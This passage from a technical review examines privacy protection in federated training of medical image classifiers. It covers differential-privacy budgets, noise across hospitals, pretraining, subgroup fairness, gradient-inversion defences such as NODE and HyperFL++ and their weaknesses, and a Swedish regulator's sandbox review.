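The standard conversion from images to patients is steep. If each image has a guarantee of (ε, δ), a patient with $q$ images has one of

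$$\left(q\varepsilon,\; q\,e^{(q-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta\right)$$

At ε = 1, a patient with four images has a budget of 4, and an attacker's 50% suspicion could rise to 98%. The second term, δ, grows even faster. Starting from Ziller's value of 8 × 10⁻⁷, it passes 1 at three images per patient when ε = 8 and at 13 when ε = 1. Any probability satisfies a limit above 1, so a patient with that many images has no guarantee.

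*Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a training run with a privacy budget of 1.99 per image. That looks strong, but one patient had contributed 124 images, and the patient-level bound guaranteed nothing. The conversion from an image-level to a patient-level bound is pessimistic, so the patient may have had some protection, but it can't be proven from this bound.

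The remedy is to sample and clip all of a patient's images together, so that the limit $C$ applies to the patient. This reduces the influence of patients with many images, but it leaves fewer independent units to mask each patient's contribution, so private training would need more noise or would use up its privacy budget sooner. The chest X-ray collection that Packhäuser's team used, for example, has more than three times as many images as patients.

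### Noise from six hospitals

If a trusted server adds the noise to the hospitals' combined update, the finished model is protected, but the server still receives each hospital's exact contribution. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) recommends protecting each record before anything leaves the hospital, so that patients don't have to trust the server or the other hospitals. The drawback is that each hospital's own noise must then be enough to hide a patient.

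Suppose six hospitals take part and hiding one patient requires noise with a standard deviation of $s$. If each hospital adds that much, the noise in the sum of their updates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6}\,s$, or about $2.45s$, because the variances of independent noise add. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so only the sum needs protection. Each hospital can then add $s/\sqrt{6}$, or about $0.41s$, which reduces the noise in the sum to $s$, 2.45 times less for the same privacy guarantee.

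Each hospital knows its own share of the noise and can subtract it from the sum, which leaves only the other five hospitals' noise, $0.91s$. If each hospital instead adds $s/\sqrt{5}$, or $0.45s$, the remaining noise is $s$, as long as no hospitals work together. Shared noise would also help against MedLeak, because the hospitals that the server isn't targeting would still add their noise to the sum.

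Brännvall, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis*, measured the difference on four tables of personal records, split evenly between simulated sites. They trained a simple statistical model and looked for the smallest ε at which its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a model trained without differential privacy. They didn't test six sites, but their results for four and eight give a range.

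| Records | Shared noise | Own noise, 4 sites | Own noise, 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.275 | 0.537 | 1.29 |
| Framingham heart study | 0.741 | 1.7 | 1.86 |
| Census income | 0.117 | 0.186 | 0.331 |
| US health survey | 0.17 | 0.219 | 0.363 |

With eight sites, hospitals adding their own noise needed a privacy budget 2.1 to 4.7 times as large, roughly what the square-root rule predicts. These budgets are too optimistic for imaging because the models are much smaller than an image classifier.

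Local noise would be a bigger drawback where hospitals hold very different numbers of images. A batch of 64 is 18% of the images at the smallest Vienna site in FLamby and 0.6% of Barcelona's. By the sampling rule, a step with ε = 1 has an effective ε of about 0.27 at the Vienna site and 0.011 at Barcelona. To match Barcelona's privacy protection, the Vienna site would have to add much more noise or stop training much earlier, although it gains the most from joint training.

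*PrivacyBench* (2026) compared privacy methods on skin-lesion images. Federated training reached 81% accuracy with a convolutional network and 87% with a vision transformer, and adding cryptographic aggregation left these at 81% and 86%. Pooled training with differential privacy reached only 62% and 59%. Eight combinations of federated training and differential privacy scored between 1% and 48%. An accuracy of 1% is far worse than guessing, so some of these runs probably failed because of poor settings. The eight results are good evidence that the two methods are easy to combine badly, but weak evidence of how much accuracy must be lost to protect privacy.

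### Starting from a model that already knows the images

Ziller's team trained from scratch because they saw no good public collection for pretraining. Later work suggests this choice accounts for much of the loss. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues trained classifiers on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections, using five sets of initial weights. The table gives the average AUROC as a percentage.

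| Starting weights | No privacy | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| Trained on everyday photographs with labels | 84.6 | 66.8 |
| Trained on 1.7 billion web images without labels | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| Trained on other chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| Trained on other chest X-rays with differential privacy | 84.4 | 77.2 |

Without differential privacy, the three conventionally pretrained models are within 2.5 points of each other. At the strictest privacy budget, the model pretrained on chest X-rays is 15 points ahead of the one pretrained on labelled everyday photographs. A model that needs only small changes has less to learn from noisy updates.

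Even with the best starting point, differential privacy lowered average sensitivity from 81.0% to 77.9% and specificity from 78.1% to 72.1%. The drop in sensitivity is about the same as the three-point loss in the earlier example, which led to 15 more missed melanomas per 500. Low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights, roughly halved the loss in AUROC on the two collections where the researchers tried it.

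Before private training began, the chest X-ray model could already recognise the same five findings, an advantage that a hospital might not be able to copy. A few private runs did best after a single pass and got worse with further training. The researchers also used a lower learning rate for the models pretrained on X-rays, which may explain part of the lead.

Pretraining a skin-lesion model on public dermoscopic archives would probably recover much of the accuracy lost on HAM10000, though none of these studies tested this. The privacy guarantee would cover only the hospital's own images, not the patients in the archive. Pretraining with differential privacy also protects those patients, but it lowered performance by about five points in the X-ray study.

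### Where the accuracy goes

In *Differential privacy representation geometry*, the same group, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, froze the features of privately trained models and fitted a new final layer, the part that turns features into a diagnosis.

For a model pretrained on everyday photographs, private training at ε = 1.0 cut the AUROC on one X-ray collection from 88.8 to 74.5. The new final layer raised it to 82.5, recovering more than half of the loss, so the features still contained useful information that the noisy final layer had used poorly. The gain was smaller for a model pretrained on chest X-rays, whose AUROC rose from 83.9 to 87.2. It was largest for pneumonia, at around 10 points for all three starting models.

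Developers could therefore try measures such as training the final layer separately or clipping its gradients differently before they loosen the privacy budget. Recovering points by fitting a new layer uses the patient data again, which adds to the privacy loss. The researchers left this additional loss to future work.

### Spending the budget unevenly

In *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD*, Huang and Xie (2025) tried to get more accuracy on HAM10000 from the same privacy budget, focusing on rare diagnoses. A model that sees few examples of a lesion tends to make large errors on it, which produce long gradients, and clipping removes most of their information. With a clipping limit of 1, a rare lesion's gradient of length 10 loses 90% of its length, while a common mole's gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged. Huang and Xie began training with a higher clipping limit and more of the budget, then reduced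 both the limit and the noise over time. This improved accuracy by 2.15% over an earlier adaptive method at ε = 3.

The study used a δ of 10⁻³, about ten times the inverse of the number of images in HAM10000. A procedure that published each record in full with a probability of one in a thousand would meet that δ and expose about ten patients. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, but the large δ makes the reported ε look better than it would at Ziller's much stricter δ.

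Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging*, gave each image its own budget. Before training, a hospital runs a gradient inversion attack on its own images and measures the SSIM of each reconstruction. It then divides the total budget so that images that are easier to rebuild get a smaller share and more noise:

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\cdot\frac{e^{-\alpha R_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha R_j}}$$

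where $R_i$ is image $i$'s share of the total SSIM and α sets how strongly the shares differ. If three images have SSIMs of 0.88, 0.65 and 0.47, then $R$ is 0.44, 0.33 and 0.24. With a total budget of 3 and α = 1, their budgets are 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10.

On COVID-19 X-rays at ε = 3, accuracy was about 68%, compared with 61% and 53% for two earlier methods, and reconstructions of the images were no better than with those methods. At ε = 1, accuracy was 59%, compared with 42% and 45%. The earlier methods set a low baseline, since random guessing would get 50% on two equally common classes.

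The guarantee is also harder to interpret than the standard one because the noise for one image depends on how easily the attack rebuilds the others, so adding a patient changes everyone's protection. The method measures only reconstruction attacks, and an image that resists them may still be easy to identify as part of the training data. The tests covered chest X-rays and retinal photographs, not skin lesions.

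Rao and colleagues protect only the images and treat the labels as public. They randomise the model's predicted probabilities during training instead of adding noise to the gradients, and report better accuracy than earlier private methods on several image collections, including the medical images in MedMNIST. On CIFAR10, a set of small everyday photos, their model reached 88.2% accuracy at ε = 4, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier method. In a skin clinic, however, the label is the diagnosis, which many patients would want to keep private.

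The method may not suit federated training either. Randomising the prediction changes the factor $\partial L/\partial z_i$ in a fully connected layer's gradients, but that factor cancels when an attacker divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient. A server that received an update from a single image might still recover the layer's input exactly.

### Which patients lose accuracy

Clipping limits the influence of unusual records, which were the easiest to identify in Knolle's audit. Patients with rare conditions therefore have the most to gain from differential privacy, but the model's accuracy may also fall most for them.

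In chest X-rays, differences between groups have been moderate. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, trained models on 193,311 X-rays from one German hospital. Overall AUROC was 87.4 at ε = 7.89, compared with 89.7 without differential privacy.

| Patients | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
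| Men | 89.5 | 87.1 | 82.7 |
| Women | 90.1 | 87.7 | 83.9 |
| Under 30 | 91.6 | 89.7 | 86.5 |
| 80 and over | 88.2 | 85.5 | 81.3 |

At ε = 7.89, performance fell about equally for men and women. It fell 2.7 points for patients aged 80 and over and 1.9 points for those under 30, even though the younger group made up less than 3% of the training images. Group size alone therefore doesn't explain the differences. The researchers concluded that private training largely did not amplify discrimination by age or sex, but that difficult diagnoses and some subgroups had larger drops in performance.

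The 2026 pretraining study found larger differences at its strictest privacy budget. The four pretrained models performed worst on patients aged 70 and over. In the worst-performing group, differential privacy lowered the AUROC by 17.7 points for the model pretrained on everyday photographs and by 5.9 points for the one pretrained on chest X-rays. A randomly initialised model had one of the smallest gaps between groups because its performance was close to chance for everyone, so a small gap is reassuring only if the worst group's score is acceptable.

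Neither X-ray study analysed results by skin tone, which matters more for a photograph of skin than for an X-ray. The HAM10000 images come from clinics in Austria and Australia, so a test on them would probably include few patients with dark skin. A hospital that adds noise to a skin-lesion model would need to measure sensitivity separately for rare cancers and for darker skin, with enough cases of each to detect a drop.

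## Defences that reshape updates without a proof

The skin-lesion models lost much of their accuracy under differential privacy at any privacy budget that gave a meaningful guarantee. One reason is that differential privacy adds noise to every entry of the gradient, whether or not that entry reveals anything about a patient. Another is that the noise stays the same size while gradients shrink as the model improves, so late in training it can obscure the gradient. Developers have therefore looked for defences that preserve more accuracy by altering only the information an attacker needs.

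Four recent examples are the shadow defence, learnable perturbation, HyperFL++ and NODE. None has a valid privacy budget, so the evidence for each is mostly that the attacks tried against it failed. No team tested its method on skin images, and the HyperFL++ team used no medical images.

### What happened to pruning and Soteria

How well gradient pruning, an older defence, seems to work depends on which attacks its developers try. A hospital sets the smallest entries of its gradient to zero, so pruning two of the four entries in (0.50, −0.02, 0.30, 0.01) gives (0.50, 0, 0.30, 0). An attacker who knows about the pruning can ignore the zeros and match the remaining entries, and there are usually many of them. After 90% pruning, a ResNet18 gradient still has about 1.1 million nonzero entries, more than seven times the number of pixel values in a 224 by 224 colour image. FedLeak matches only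 the largest entries, which pruning keeps.

Soteria changes the gradient of a single fully connected layer. It looks for a small change to that layer's input that would spoil the reconstructed image as much as possible. Its developers reported that it withstood the attacks of Zhu's and Geiping's teams. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, discarded the altered layer's gradient, matched all the others, and reconstructed the images almost perfectly.

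*Learning to Invert* (2022) describes a more general attack. The attacker takes images similar to the hospital's, computes their gradients, applies the hospital's defence to those gradients, and trains a network to turn the result back into images. The attack worked against pruning, added noise, and sign compression, which sends only the sign of each gradient entry. The attacker needs suitable images, which public dermoscopic archives would supply.

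*SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) retested five defences, including pruning and Soteria, on handwritten digits. An attacker who knew how each one worked could get around them all. The researchers concluded that a defence should change every part of the gradient irreversibly. They were arguing for their own method, but this conclusion fits the earlier failures. They left out defences based on random noise because the usual way to attack randomised defences, averaging over the possible random choices, doesn't work on them.

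*Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) notes that the defences it attacks had all reportedly withstood earlier attacks. Withstanding existing attacks is therefore only weak evidence that a new defence works.

### The shadow defence

Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, have each hospital attack itself first. The hospital owns a "shadow model", an image generator trained on public images of the same kind, and uses it in each round as follows:

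1. The hospital computes a trial update from its images and keeps it private.
2. The shadow model tries to rebuild each image from the trial update.
3. The hospital compares each rebuilt image with the original. The pixels that match best get the most noise.
4. It weakens the noise in the areas that the diagnostic model relies on most.
5. It trains on the noisy images and sends that update.

The noise's peak rises during training from 19% of the image's highest pixel value to about 52%, because Hatamizadeh's team had found that the normalisation averages reveal more in later rounds.

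The researchers copied that team's set-up, including the ninth hospital with its single image, and used chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The F1 score in the table combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| | No defence | Differential privacy | Shadow defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, F1 | 0.978 | 0.860 | 0.967 |
| SSIM, attack with a learned prior | 0.486 | 0.464 | 0.286 |
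| SSIM, attack without one | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.384 |
| Retina, F1 | 0.870 | 0.798 | 0.861 |
| SSIM, attack with a learned prior | 0.411 | 0.409 | 0.245 |
| SSIM, attack without one | 0.411 | 0.359 | 0.277 |

The shadow defence reduces F1 by about one point and lowers SSIM in every test. Targeting the noise also helped, since weak untargeted noise added to the X-rays gave a lower F1 (0.953) and a higher SSIM (0.377) than the shadow defence.

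The defence protected less against the attack without a learned prior. On chest X-rays, that attack's reconstructions had a PSNR of 17.1 dB with and without the defence. The defence did best against the attack with a learned prior, which it imitates by using an image generator in its shadow model.

These averages are also a poor guide to the risk for the most exposed patients. Even without a defence, software could match only 1.9% of the reconstructed X-rays to the right original, and the defence reduced this to 0.6%. The patient most at risk was the one at the ninth hospital, where protection was weakest because the shadow model overfits when it learns from a single image. Under the attack without a prior, the ninth hospital was the only one whose leakage stayed clearly above that of a generic X-ray.

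Raising the noise over time is also risky because it leaves the early rounds with the least protection. Balunović and colleagues found models especially vulnerable early in training, and *CENSOR* (2025), another defence paper, places most of the threat in the first few passes through the data. In the retinal tests, hospitals with few images already leaked heavily in the early rounds.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence. Jiang, Ma and Yang describe one step of the noise calculation as difficult to reverse "unless the mapping function is known in advance". But the operator of a federation's server would normally know that function, and may have supplied the software. Such an operator could add the same kind of noise to public images and train a network to remove it, as in *Learning to Invert*.

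The defence could reduce accuracy more on skin images than on X-rays. When the researchers tried it on photographs of faces, F1 fell from 0.916 to 0.791, which they attribute to noise obscuring the features that distinguish people. Skin-lesion models also depend on fine detail, such as pigment patterns. With a vision transformer, F1 on chest X-rays fell from 0.944 to 0.901, although the attacks had failed even without the defence, so a hospital using that type of model would lose accuracy without gaining protection against them.

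### Learnable perturbation

*Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks for Biomedical Images via Learnable Data Perturbation* (Jiang, Firouzi and Chakrabarty, 2025) describes a defence that adds noise inside the model. The first layers turn an image into features, and the hospital adds random noise to them. The noisy features then go to two branches, a predictor that makes the diagnosis and a decoder that tries to rebuild the image.

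The two branches train against each other. If $r$ is the correlation between the original image and the decoder's version, the decoder minimises $1-|r|$, while the diagnostic training minimises

$$\text{classification error}+\alpha\,|r|$$

The model learns features that are useful for diagnosis but poor for rebuilding the image. The hospital can set the noise level itself or let the model learn a separate level for each feature before federated training begins.

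The medical test used BloodMNIST, a set of 17,092 microscope pictures of blood cells, each only 28 by 28 pixels. The attacker applied Geiping's method to an update computed from five passes through eight images. PSNR fell from 14.1 dB without a defence to between 6.0 and 6.6 dB with one, while the model's accuracy stayed at around 90%. Differential privacy could lower PSNR almost as far, but only with enough noise to reduce accuracy.

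The noise probably didn't stop the attack, because PSNR hardly changed when the researchers varied the noise's average from 0.0001 to 10. The decoder and the altered training goal are more likely explanations. At a PSNR of 6 dB, the typical pixel error is half the full intensity range, much worse than a blank rectangle would give. Such a bad result suggests that the search failed, and, as Valadi's team pointed out, a failed search doesn't show that the gradient lacks the information.

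The researchers also report a 12.5% reduction in the attacker's accuracy at classifying the rebuilt images. If they measured this on the batch of eight, the difference is one image.

This attacker also knew nothing about the defence. Jiang, Firouzi and Chakrabarty acknowledge that attackers can learn how a defence works after some rounds of training, and leave that problem for later work.

### HyperFL++

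The other defences disturb an update, but HyperFL++ changes what the hospitals send. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, use a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network. Each hospital has a private code $v_i$, a list of 128 numbers that it learns during training. The hypernetwork $h$, with weights $\varphi_i$, turns the code into the weights of the hospital's feature extractor:

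$$\theta_i = h(v_i;\varphi_i)$$

The hospital sends only $\varphi_i$, and the server averages these as usual. The code and the final classifier never leave the hospital.

Guo and colleagues consider gradient inversion infeasible here because the server has neither the classifier nor the feature extractor's weights, so it can't compute the gradient that a guessed image would produce. Keeping the classifier private also hides the last layer's gradient, which can reveal the diagnoses.

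However, the update may reveal more than the researchers assume. In the simplest design, which their earlier HyperFL used, the hypernetwork's last layer multiplies a short list of hidden values $z$ by a table of weights $\varphi$ to produce $\theta$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi_{rj}} = z_r\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}$$

so after one training step, each row of the table's gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a single number. If $z$ is (2, 3) and the ordinary gradient is (0.1, −0.2), the rows are (0.2, −0.4) and (0.3, −0.6). Both point in the same direction as the original, and direction is all that cosine matching uses. Comparing the rows also gives $z$ up to a common factor, and hence the feature extractor's weights up to the same factor. The attacker would then be missing mainly the classifier.

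HyperFL++ compresses the table by building each row from two shorter lists, which mixes the gradient's entries together and should make this harder. For one test network, it also cuts how many numbers are sent per round from 6.9 million to 84,556, fewer than the 106,400 that ordinary federated averaging sends. Nobody appears to have tested whether the compression hides enough to protect patient images.

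The tests used handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and small everyday photographs. On the CIFAR-10 photographs with 20 participants, HyperFL++ reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for federated averaging and 29% to 52% for three methods based on differential privacy. Geiping's attack reconstructed single images with a PSNR of 16.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.64 under federated averaging, and 8.3 dB and 0.28 under HyperFL++.

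The gain in accuracy probably comes from letting each participant have its own classifier, since the researchers gave participants very different mixes of classes. Hospitals differ in this way too. Private layers improved Memorial Sloan Kettering's poor results in the skin-lesion benchmark, so a federation training on dermoscopic images might also benefit.

Guo and colleagues wrote down the problem that an attacker who knows the design would have to solve, but they ran only the standard attack. They proved that training converges and that a model trained on enough data will work on new cases, but they proved nothing about privacy.

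### NODE

In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Lianhai Ren and Chi Zhang add noise only at right angles to the gradient. The hospital draws random noise, removes the part that points along its gradient $g$, and rescales the remainder so that the defended gradient $g'$ has a chosen cosine similarity with the true one:

$$\frac{\langle g,g'\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}=\cos\theta=\alpha$$

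At α = 0.2, the angle θ is about 78 degrees and the noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient. If the gradient is (3, 4), of length 5, one possible noise vector is (−19.6, 14.7), and the hospital then sends (−16.6, 18.7). With two weights, the only other possible noise vector points the opposite way, but with millions of weights there are infinitely many directions at right angles to the gradient.

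Training still works because the defended gradient contains the whole true gradient, and the noise averages out over many steps. The noise also shrinks along with the gradient, so it doesn't dominate late in training.

The angle must stay below 90 degrees. *CENSOR* proposed gradients at a right angle to the true gradient, and Ren and Zhang prove that a step in such a direction cannot reduce the loss if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). They report that a mistake in CENSOR's defence function had left in some of the true gradient, and that training may fail once the mistake is corrected. Even uncorrected, CENSOR lowered the F1 score on chest X-rays from 0.978 to 0.810 in Jiang, Ma and Yang's tests.

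### What the NODE theorems cover

The first main result is that a model trained with NODE ends up at the same minimum as one trained without it, if the loss is strongly convex, its gradient changes smoothly and the step size is small enough. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and for them a second theorem shows only that the gradients shrink towards zero, which could happen at a poor solution. The step-size condition is also restrictive. The largest step the theorem allows is α² times the usual limit, or 25 times smaller at α = 0.2 and 100 times smaller at α = 0.1.

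The second result is a lower bound on the attacker's error. Suppose that changing an image by a distance of 1 changes its gradient by at most $l_g$. Then any image that produces the defended gradient must differ from the true image by at least

$$\frac{\lVert g'-g\rVert}{l_g}$$

In the example above, the noise has a length of 24.5, so with $l_g=100$ the distance is at least 0.245. Spread over the 150,528 values of a colour image, that is about 0.0006 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small to see. The bound is useful only if $l_g$ is small, and $l_g$ is hard to calculate for a real network.

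The bound also assumes that some image exists for every possible gradient. A network with millions of weights has far more possible gradients than there are images, so most defended gradients match no image. A real attacker looks for the image whose gradient is closest, which may well be the patient's.

Ren and Zhang also present a theorem that gives NODE the same privacy budget as ordinary differentially private training with a certain noise level, as long as no single image's gradient is too long compared with the average. This guarantee cannot hold, because NODE makes the length of the gradient the hospital sends a fixed multiple of the true gradient's length. At α = 0.2 the multiple is five, so if a batch's gradient has length 5.0 with a patient's image and 4.9 without it, the hospital sends a vector of length 25.0 or 24.5. An attacker who knows the other images can tell with certainty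 whether the patient's image was included, and differential privacy has to hold even against that attacker.

Less well-informed attackers could also benefit. Suppose an attacker already has a patient's image and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it. If the hospital trained on that image alone, the image's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the update. For a network with 11 million weights, an unrelated direction would typically give about 0.0003. If the hospital trained on a batch of 16 images with equally long, unrelated gradients, the similarity would still be about 0.05. NODE may therefore hide what an image looks like but still reveal that the hospital trained on it.

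### What the NODE tests measured

The chest X-ray tests used a ResNet18 with three simulated hospitals, batches of 16, and one training step per round. Ren and Zhang also replaced the network's usual activation function with one that makes the network easier to attack. The table shows the two strongest of the five attacks. CI-Net, from 2023, searches the weights of an image-generating network instead of pixels, and the other attack uses a diffusion model.

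| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, CI-Net | SSIM, diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Pruning | 86.1% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Soteria | 89.0% | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Noise on every entry | 85.0% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| NODE, α = 0.2 | 89.8% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |

NODE gave the best combination of accuracy and protection, and it added far less computing time than Soteria. On everyday photographs, a pass through the data took 103 seconds with NODE, compared with 84 without a defence and 9,349 with Soteria.

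Soteria reduced the SSIM to 0.02 against Zhu's 2019 attack, which looks like near-perfect protection, but it gave no protection against CI-Net. NODE's row should be read with that in mind.

All five attacks treated NODE's output as an ordinary gradient. An attacker who knew about NODE would know α and could use it to calculate the true gradient's length exactly, then search for images whose gradients have that length and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the update. The attacker could also combine several rounds, because the noise is new each time while a small hospital's images stay the same. It is unknown whether this would be enough to rebuild an image. NODE does meet Luo and colleagues' two conditions better than pruning or Soteria, because it changes the whole gradient and the server can't simply subtract the noise.

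### When a hospital could use one

A hospital could reasonably use one of these methods where differential privacy would cause too many missed cancers, provided that it treats the method as an extra obstacle for an honest-but-curious server. The main protection should come from secure aggregation, a minimum number of images and training steps per round, and a model design that the hospitals agreed in advance. These measures matter more because none of the four main sets of tests included a malicious server. The finished model would still need an audit for membership inference, since a defence designed to spoil reconstructions may leave that risk unchanged.

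For a federation training on dermoscopic images, NODE would be the easiest to try. It needs no extra model, and each hospital can apply it before masking its update. But the researchers tested it with one training step per round, while Barcelona's site in FLamby would take 156. Adding noise with a norm five to ten times that of the whole round's weight change might disrupt training, and nobody has reported trying it. HyperFL++ would suit hospitals with very different patients, but it has yet to be tested on medical images.

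Hospitals can run such a trial on public skin-lesion collections without putting new patients at risk. They could train on HAM10000 with and without the defence and compare sensitivity for melanoma under the same threshold rule. They could then hire someone with full knowledge of the defence to attack the updates from both the first and last rounds. If the attacker recovers any lesions, the hospitals should report how many and from which sites.

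## The Swedish two-hospital pilot and the law

A hospital that has chosen a defence must still show that it may lawfully send out its model updates. In 2022, two Swedish health-care providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg, raised this question with IMY, Sweden's privacy authority, before training a model together on patient records. IMY's answer depended on whether a model's weights can contain personal data.

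### From skin lesions to heart failure

The providers worked with AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI. According to *Improving Swedish healthcare ecosystem using Flower* (2022), the summary of a talk in Cambridge, they began with the SIIM-ISIC 2020 collection of skin-lesion images, which they used for detecting melanoma and generating new images of lesions. Because that collection was already public, the work could not settle whether the providers could train on their own patients' records.

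The project IMY reviewed used tables instead of images. Its model would predict whether a heart failure patient would return to hospital within 30 days of a stay. Each row described one stay, with values such as the patient's sex, age and days in hospital, and recorded whether the patient came back. The partners did not use real patient data during the project, so IMY was assessing a plan.

The review was IMY's first "regulatory sandbox", in which the authority advises an innovator through workshops and then publishes its reasoning. A sandbox gives no exemption from the law. AI Sweden's *Regulatory Pilot Testbed* describes the pilot as a chance for the partners to test their ideas in dialogue with the authority. About 15 people took part in the autumn of 2022, and IMY published *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* in March 2023.

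### Training on a hospital's own records

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Article 9 also bans using health data unless an exception applies. IMY considered that the providers could rely on a task in the public interest as the legal basis, and on the exception for providing health care, which applies only if staff have a duty of confidentiality. Both need support in national law, so whether the providers could use the data depended on Sweden's Patient Data Act.

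That Act lists the purposes for which a provider may use patient data. The closest match was developing and securing the quality of care. Lawmakers in the mid-1990s had explained quality work in terms of tracking incidents and complications, and had not considered AI, but IMY treated their explanation as a description of practice at the time, which left room for new methods. The National Board of Health and Welfare favoured the same reading and thought a tool like this one could count as quality work if the provider could expect it to lead to better and safer care.

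IMY concluded that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own records. The same reasoning would probably apply to a skin clinic that trains a melanoma classifier to improve its own care. The reasoning would be weaker for a model that a hospital trained mainly to sell.

### How weights could reveal a patient

The providers told IMY that a local model might "remember" records it had trained on, although federated learning was supposed to avoid any exchange of patient data. IMY examined two attacks that either provider could run on the other, using only the shared model and its own patient records.

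The first attack was membership inference. The attacking provider gives the shared model records of real patients from its own training data and of invented patients. It then trains a second model to tell the two groups apart from the shared model's answers, and uses it to test other combinations of values, such as a 67-year-old woman with blood type AB. If a combination seems to have been in the training data but matches none of the attacker's own patients, it probably came from the other provider. Everyone in the training data had heart failure, so membership would reveal the diagnosis.

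The other attack, model inversion, is an attempt to recover the values in a record from the finished model. In IMY's description, the attacker starts with a random record, adjusts its values until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, and then concludes that such a record was probably in the training data. That inference is weak, because the model could make the same prediction for a very ill patient whose record was not in the training data.

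The providers estimated that a successful attack would take specialist knowledge, deliberate intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY's report describes no trial of either attack and gives no success rate. In its English summary, IMY called obtaining the other party's data "possible, albeit cumbersome", so it concluded that the providers would be disclosing personal data to each other. It added that this conclusion may not hold for other forms of federated learning.

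IMY's conclusion holds despite the weak account of model inversion, because membership inference alone would be enough to support it. The risk is also highest in a federation of two, since each provider can work out the other's weights exactly from the combined model. But IMY based its conclusion on being unable to rule out a disclosure, and few models trained on patient records would pass a test that required a developer to rule out any leak.

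### Why a disclosure needed its own legal basis

Once IMY treated the exchange of weights as a disclosure, the providers needed a legal basis for the exchange as well. The GDPR's public-interest basis might have covered it, but Swedish law was a bigger obstacle.

The Patient Data Act allows quality work in a provider's own operations. Region Halland could argue that it needed Sahlgrenska's data to build a model good enough for its own patients, but IMY was unsure whether the Act allows this, because the Act has a separate rule for disclosures. That rule lets a provider hand over data where another law provides for it. Under the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act, a Swedish public authority must give another authority information on request unless the information is secret. Patient data is generally secret, and lifting the secrecy requires support in law.

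IMY did not examine whether any such provision applied. It also left open who would be legally responsible for the central server and whether either provider could lawfully process data from the other. IMY therefore did not forbid the project, but the providers still had no identified legal basis for the disclosure. The simplest solution would have been to show that the weights contained no personal data, because patient secrecy would then not have prevented the providers from sharing them.

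### Testing noise and encryption after the pilot

IMY suggested several ways to strengthen protection, including simpler models, shorter training and differential privacy, but did not investigate them. *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning* (Brännvall, Linge and Östman, June 2023) reports experiments on two of the options, differential privacy and homomorphic encryption. The researchers worked at AI Sweden and the research institute RISE.

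The experiments used two public datasets. One listed eight attributes, such as medical risk factors, for 1,000 people, and a ten-weight model used these to predict future heart disease. The other was DermaMNIST, a version of the HAM10000 skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses. The image model was a ResNet18 pretrained on everyday photographs, with only its top layer of 3,591 weights trained on DermaMNIST. The table shows accuracy at different privacy budgets.

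| Privacy budget | Heart-disease table | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| ε = 30 | 68.2% | 45.1% |
| ε = 10 | 68.6% | 41.5% |
| ε = 3 | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| ε = 1 | 67.9% | 35.6% |
| ε = 0.1 | 67.3% | 19.2% |

On the skin images, the protected models were much less accurate than the unprotected one, even at ε = 30. A model that always answered "mole" would be right about 67% of the time. The unprotected model did slightly worse than that and the protected ones far worse, which suggests that poor training settings lowered accuracy as well as the privacy protection. The researchers called the results for differential privacy inconclusive.

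The heart-disease result is more relevant to the Swedish pilot, which also used tabular data. At ε = 1, the model lost about one percentage point, which is within the uncertainty of the measurement. Differential privacy might therefore have met IMY's objection with little loss of performance. However, the pilot's model may have had more than ten weights, and its guarantee would have needed to cover each patient instead of each hospital stay, because a per-stay guarantee is weaker for readmitted patients.

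For the encryption tests, Brännvall and colleagues arranged the hospitals in a tree. Each hospital encrypts its weights and passes them up, the hospitals above add them without decrypting, and the hospital at the top decrypts only the final sum. With two hospitals, accuracy on the skin images was 68.3% with encryption and 68.5% without. The better of two encryption schemes packed all 3,591 weights into a 162 KB file, up from 92 KB unencrypted. The other scheme encrypted each weight separately and needed at least 19 MB. If hospitals trained all 11.5 million weights, the researchers estimated that an encrypted update would be almost 460 MB and that adding two of them would take 3.4 seconds.

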